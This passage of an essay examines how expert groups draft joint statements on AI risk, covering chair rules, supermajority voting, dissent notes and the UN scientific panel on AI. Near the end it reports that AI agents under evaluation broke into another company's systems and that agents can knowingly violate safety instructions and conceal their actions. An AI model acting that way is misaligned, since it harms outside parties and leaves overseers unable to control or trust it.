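The versions above cannot isolate what comments do to a draft, because so much else changed between them. Experiments can come closer. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of a drafting system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, who discussed political questions through written comments. A session worked roughly like this:

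1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted several possible group statements. Another model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the rankings to choose one.
3. Each member criticised the chosen statement.
4. The system used the criticisms to write and select a revised statement, and the members compared it with the first.

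People generally preferred the revised statements. In a separate comparison with statements by human mediators, they chose the machine's version 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement between members' own views also rose by about eight percentage points within groups. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

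The treatment of minority opinions bears most directly on the dilution claim. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after criticism gave the minority more than its proportional weight. A lone dissenter in a group of five could therefore influence the wording without holding a veto. This fits the experience of climate assessments, where reviewers' comments tend to add qualifications and examples. A revision can also please everyone more while diluting the majority's position.

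In a 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the material from which a model wrote a group's statement. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. Organisers who want a particular scientist to sign would do well to ask for that scientist's comments early.

Critics have doubted how far the results extend. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, told the *Guardian* that some minorities might be too small to influence the statements even though the outcome affected them most, and that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another. In 2025, the political theorists Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argued that such tools can help people find possible agreements but warned against letting the tools make binding decisions. The human mediators were ordinary participants with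 a financial incentive to do well, so outperforming them doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

The bigger gap for texts on AI risk is that nobody measured specificity. A group can find a statement clear and informative even if it assigns no duty to anyone and sets no deadline. The participants also didn't have to answer to employers or put their names to a public document. There seems to be no independent replication with scientists drafting a policy text.

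Older research on the Delphi method applies more directly to the missing number. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Repeated rounds therefore need not end in a vaguer answer. The Venice group could have asked each member what share of research spending would be suitable, shown them the results, asked again, and published the median and range.

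### What seems to favour sharpening

Revision most clearly sharpened the *Science* paper, which had a small group of 25 authors, with people in charge of the writing. The paper marks two of them, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, as equal contributors, and they may have done much of the drafting. A pair of core drafters can keep definitions consistent and decide which of two overlapping suggestions to use. But a larger group can also produce a more specific text. The Venice statement had more signatories than the Beijing one and a more developed procedure for proving safety.

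Selection for agreement probably matters more. Nobody who thought governments should leave AI companies alone would have joined the 2023 preprint, so the group could use its revisions to work out how auditors should get access rather than whether they should. In the intersection model, everyone was likely to accept each proposed clause. The same selection makes the more specific text weaker evidence of what experts in general believe.

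Groups whose members think too much alike also have drawbacks. In 2019, Feng Shi and colleagues reported that Wikipedia articles tended to be better when their editors came from both the political left and right than when most shared one outlook. The mixed teams argued longer and paid closer attention to the substance. But the study was observational, and Wikipedia editors who lose an argument can't withdraw a famous name from the text, as a prominent signatory of a joint statement can. The result suggests recruiting people who share an aim but disagree about methods.

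Meeting repeatedly helped the IDAIS groups when they returned to unfinished work. The Beijing signatories set the red lines that the Oxford group had only called for, and the Venice signatories developed the Beijing idea of proof into a procedure. When the organisers chose a new subject, the new statement often left out earlier details. If a standing group had been required to report at each meeting on the questions left open at the last one, it might have replaced "substantially" with a number.

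New evidence and ready-made proposals also seem to help. Researchers had published detailed arguments for white-box audits and safety cases before the *Science* group adopted them, and experiments on deception preceded the firmer language in Shanghai. Participants cannot do that research during a three-day meeting, but they can agree to use it if it is already finished.

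## Chairs, supermajorities and published dissent

A group can avoid giving every member a veto by letting a chair settle disputes, letting a large majority overrule a few objectors, or publishing objections alongside the text. Groups writing about AI have tried versions of all three, and each has drawbacks.

### A chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has unusually clear written rules. They appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which came out three months before the first version of the report. The procedure works as follows:

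1. Each country that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park nominates one member of an advisory panel, and so does the United Nations.
2. The chair decides what the report will cover and appoints the writers.
3. The panel comments on drafts, and the chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus.
4. If they fail, the chair decides. The chair also has the final say on wording.
5. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can ask for a note of their views in a footnote or an appendix.

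A panel member can therefore argue against a sentence but cannot block it. Governments have much more control over climate summaries, which they approve line by line. They may have accepted less control here partly because the rules also forbid policy recommendations, which gives them less reason to fight over the text. The IPCC avoids prescribing policies too, so this can't be the only reason. The schedule probably also mattered, since 30 governments would have struggled to negotiate every line in the six months or so that the writers had.

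In May 2024, Bengio published both the interim version of the report and the *Science* paper on extreme risks. As a co-author of the paper, he could ask companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but the report's neutrality limited him as its chair to describing methods for reducing risks without recommending them. Even so, the conclusion of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) comes close to a recommendation when it invokes the precautionary principle and "an urgent need" to put resources into addressing the risks.

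The chair can also decide whose comments the writers see. Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to contribute to the next version. Its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the UK government's web page introducing that version, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the writers included feedback "where needed". The page's claim that industry and governments had no influence over the content can therefore be true only if "influence" means control.

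### One dissenter out of 32

The interim report's "Differing views" page contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland. In one, he called the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. In the other, he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

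Seoighe later described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), so others may have shared these objections. The other 31 panel members had no notes printed, but this doesn't show they agreed with everything. Some may have persuaded the chair to change the text earlier, and some may not have cared enough to object in public.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
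|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN | The same, plus the OECD | Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations |
| Panel's role | Advises the chair | Advises the chair | Advises the chair, with "technical feedback only" |
| Section for dissent | Two notes from one member | None | None |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has no section for differing views, although Seoighe was still on the panel. It acknowledges that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions" but does not specify who disagreed about what.

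One passage in the full report fits Seoighe's complaint about tone. The writers had already said in the interim report that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. In the full report they added that uncertainty can make people fatalistic, and that AI "does not happen to us". Seoighe's note may have prompted the addition, or the writers may have thought of it themselves.

The subjects he found missing took longer to appear. The 2025 contents list has no section on education or human rights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then narrowed the second full report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping privacy, bias and copyright, and pointed to a new UN panel for broader concerns such as human rights. The Irish objection did not widen the text it was attached to, but the UN panel's first report has sections on both education and human rights.

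*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published in October 2025 between the two full reports, already contained the phrase "technical feedback only". The phrase protects panel members, since a nominee from a government that opposes regulation can correct an error without appearing to support the conclusions. But it also makes dissent notes seem unnecessary, because panel members haven't endorsed anything. The 2024 and 2025 disclaimers were similarly odd in stating that the report did not represent the views of the chair, who had the final say over every word. The 2026 disclaimer is more careful, saying that the report does not "necessarily" represent the chair's views.

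With so few dissent notes, readers have to learn about disagreement from the main text. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divided expert opinion on losing control of AI within several years into three camps. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is better than averaging the three into "a moderate risk", which would express only the last view. But the report did not estimate the size of each camp, so its description would be the same whether nine-tenths of experts considered the risk implausible or nine-tenths considered it likely.

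For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used work from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios, but they still write in the summary that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range may be an honest account of what experts know, but it rules out very little.

### The 90% rule at Asilomar

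The Future of Life Institute used a vote instead of a chair in January 2017, when it brought AI researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed published opinions on managing AI into a list of principles, then revised the list after surveying the people who planned to attend. At the conference, small groups suggested changes and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

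This is a supermajority rule, under which a clause passes if a fixed share of members, set above half, accepts it. The table compares several rules for a group of 40. The last two columns give the chance that a clause passes if each member independently has a 95% or 51% chance of accepting it.

| Rule | Votes needed | Objectors who can block | Passes at 95% | Passes at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
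| Unanimity | 40 | 1 | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 36 | 5 | 95% | Under 0.1% |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 14 | Over 99.9% | 3% |
| Simple majority | 21 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 49% |

Lowering the threshold from unanimity to 90% keeps many clauses that only a few people dislike, but it does almost nothing for a clause that splits the group in half. The Asilomar rule would therefore still leave out the most divisive questions.

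Wide support for each principle does not guarantee wide support for the whole list. If every principle had 90% support and the objections were independent, only about 9% of participants would accept all 23. If the same people objected every time, 90% would accept them all. If the objections were spread evenly, every participant could reject at least two principles. Signing the list afterwards was therefore a separate decision from voting on each principle.

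A vote can also hide the reasons for someone's support. One principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the list, agreed with the principle as written but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. A survey that measured only support for the principle would group him with people who fear that superhuman AI is near, a concern he considers a distraction.

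The organisers' account does not list the principles that fell short or give the exact support for those that passed. Publishing this information would have taken little effort. Readers could have learned something about expert opinion from a principle that 85% of the participants supported, even though it missed the threshold.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting clause by clause can also produce a text that makes no sense. Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla vote on three claims. The first is that AI systems able to escape human control are less than five years away. The second is that if they are that close, governments should license AI companies now. The third is that governments should license AI companies now.

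| | Systems are close | If they are close, license now | License now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent. Boris thinks the systems are close but that licences wouldn't help. Carla would want licences if the systems were close, but she thinks they are decades away. But together the three voted that the systems are close, that this would justify licences, and that governments should not require licences.

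The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed a similar problem in courts with several judges. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it allows members any consistent combination of opinions, weights members equally, and treats every claim the same way.

Drafters would notice the contradiction if the claims were next to each other, but they might miss it in a long report. They might also leave out the claim about licences because it failed, which would remove the contradiction. But many readers would then conclude from the other two claims that the group wanted licences, though two of its three members oppose them.

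If Ana, Boris and Carla voted only on the first two claims and accepted whatever follows from them, they would call for licences that only Ana wants. If they voted only on licences, they would oppose them without giving a shared reason. A chair could choose a consistent position, but one person's judgement would then outweigh the others'. A unanimity rule would avoid inconsistency only by excluding all three claims.

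A high enough threshold also prevents the problem. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each part of a three-part contradiction, then fewer than a third reject each part, so at least one member must accept all three, which nobody with consistent views can do. The majorities in the example are exactly two-thirds, which is just too small. For a contradiction with *k* parts, the threshold must be more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. The 90% rule therefore rules out contradictions with up to nine parts, but it also rejects many claims that most members believe.

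### The United Nations panel

In 2025, governments had to decide how a new UN scientific panel on AI should work. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed combining a supermajority rule with notes of dissent. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report by consensus, including "all credible positions" on each issue to make agreement easier. A council of 40 governments would then review it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require the support of two-thirds of the council. The council would approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not.

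Morse and colleagues departed from the IPCC's consensus rule because AI changes quickly and the report had to come out every year. Under their plan, no single government could delete a sentence, but 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a finding, and 14 could withhold approval from the whole report. The expert committee would still have to agree on which positions were credible, so some arguments about content would become disputes over whose views deserved inclusion.

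The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a council of this kind. It appointed 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations promises that their findings are not subject to its review or approval. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out its rules of procedure.

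EU law is more specific about the scientific panel that supports the AI Act. The European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) requires the panel to adopt its rules by simple majority and to include rules on voting, including a "silence procedure". Under this procedure, a proposal usually passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. This saves time, but it counts a member who was too busy to read the draft as a supporter.

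The UN panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026 and released its first output on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the content as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It then describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer does not specify how many members had to accept a finding.

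A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had presented "a smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreements. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and show minority positions. One of the critics, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

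Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel's wish to be neutral affected what it wrote. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, which leaves out the people who build and train them. Salvaggio argues that this is a political choice and that governments may copy the definition into policy. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole text, because the panel also blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. If any member objected, a published note of dissent could have alerted readers to the issue.

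Pouget and colleagues warned in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks. So far that doesn't seem to have happened. The panel's first summary says poor risk management may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues thought the summary gave catastrophic risks too much attention compared with existing harms.

The panel was blunter in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's brief on the incident, warns that current training can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. It describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". The brief appeared as an "advance unedited version",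 and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Loose procedures may therefore have helped the panel publish a strong text quickly, but they also mean that outsiders don't know whether all 40 members would have chosen those words.

The UN report and the International AI Safety Report should not count as two independent assessments. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four other panel members wrote for or advised on the safety report's January 2025 edition. Both texts warn policymakers about an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Giving a chair the final say makes a text more coherent, but if several groups choose the same chair, their texts may share that person's mistakes.

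### Asking about one proposal at a time

A survey can show the spread of expert opinion without requiring anyone to agree on a text. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits.

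Like clause-by-clause signing, the survey showed which proposals had nearly universal support and which had only a majority. But the researchers chose the experts and the statements, and people who dislike the idea of such rules may have been less likely to respond.

In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Safety incident reporting, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas. This was far below the 98% in the earlier survey, but the questions were different. An expert can think that companies ought to perform audits and still doubt that audits will prevent a biological attack.

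In 2025, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists on 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security, and used their ratings to rank the areas. Unlike majority votes on pairs of topics, average scores always produce a ranking. But averaging treats one specialist's four out of five as equal to another's, even if one of them rates more generously.

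These surveys came before AI models broke into outside systems in 2026, and opinions may have changed since. The researchers write the questions, so they still have the kind of influence that comes with writing a first draft. Respondents do not sign the results jointly, so no expert has publicly accepted them as a group position. An official who assembles the most popular answers into a programme could also run into the discursive dilemma and end up with a combination that no respondent supports.

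### Whether to print disagreement

Opponents of a text can quote any dissent printed in it. A company that wants to avoid regulation could cite Seoighe's complaint about the negative tone without mentioning that the panel had 31 other members. Cigarette makers used a similar tactic for decades. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo about how to compete with the evidence that smoking causes disease.

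In a 2020 review of research on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that audiences tend to respond badly to disagreement among experts, as in the climate experiments. They did not find the same pattern for technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error. A group that wants to persuade people in the short term therefore has a reason to keep its disagreements private.

When a joint paper leaves out its authors' doubts, outsiders may discover them later. In a March 2020 paper on the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19, five scientists wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. In 2023, a US congressional committee released private messages showing that some of them had taken a laboratory accident seriously while working on the paper. The scientists replied that they had changed their minds as they examined the evidence, as scientists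 should. But critics accused them of a cover-up, an accusation that would have been harder to make if the paper had described the earlier doubts.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues measured the effect of another exposure, the theft and publication of climate scientists' emails in 2009. Americans' trust in climate scientists fell afterward, mainly among people who were conservative or strongly individualistic. Official inquiries found that the scientists had not fabricated data. Neither case shows what would have happened if the scientists had been more open from the start, so the evidence that hiding dissent reduces trust is weaker than the evidence that showing dissent makes a statement less persuasive.

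Serious disagreements are also harder to keep secret in a large group. If each of 40 members independently had a 2% chance of ever revealing a disagreement, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 55%. Organisers who hide a dispute have to consider how readers will react after a leak as well as on publication day.

Dissent notes can also strengthen a text. Suppose Carla threatens to leave unless the group deletes a request for eight weeks of outside testing. If she can add a note explaining why she thinks two weeks are enough, she may stay, and the group can keep both the request and her signature. But the drafters may stop listening to her once a note is available, even if she has found a real mistake.

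A signed note is least useful to members who fear their employers. The group could instead hold an anonymous vote on each disputed sentence and print the result beside it. If the UN panel reported that 34 of its 40 members accepted a finding, an opponent could still cite the disagreement, but readers would know that it was limited to six members.
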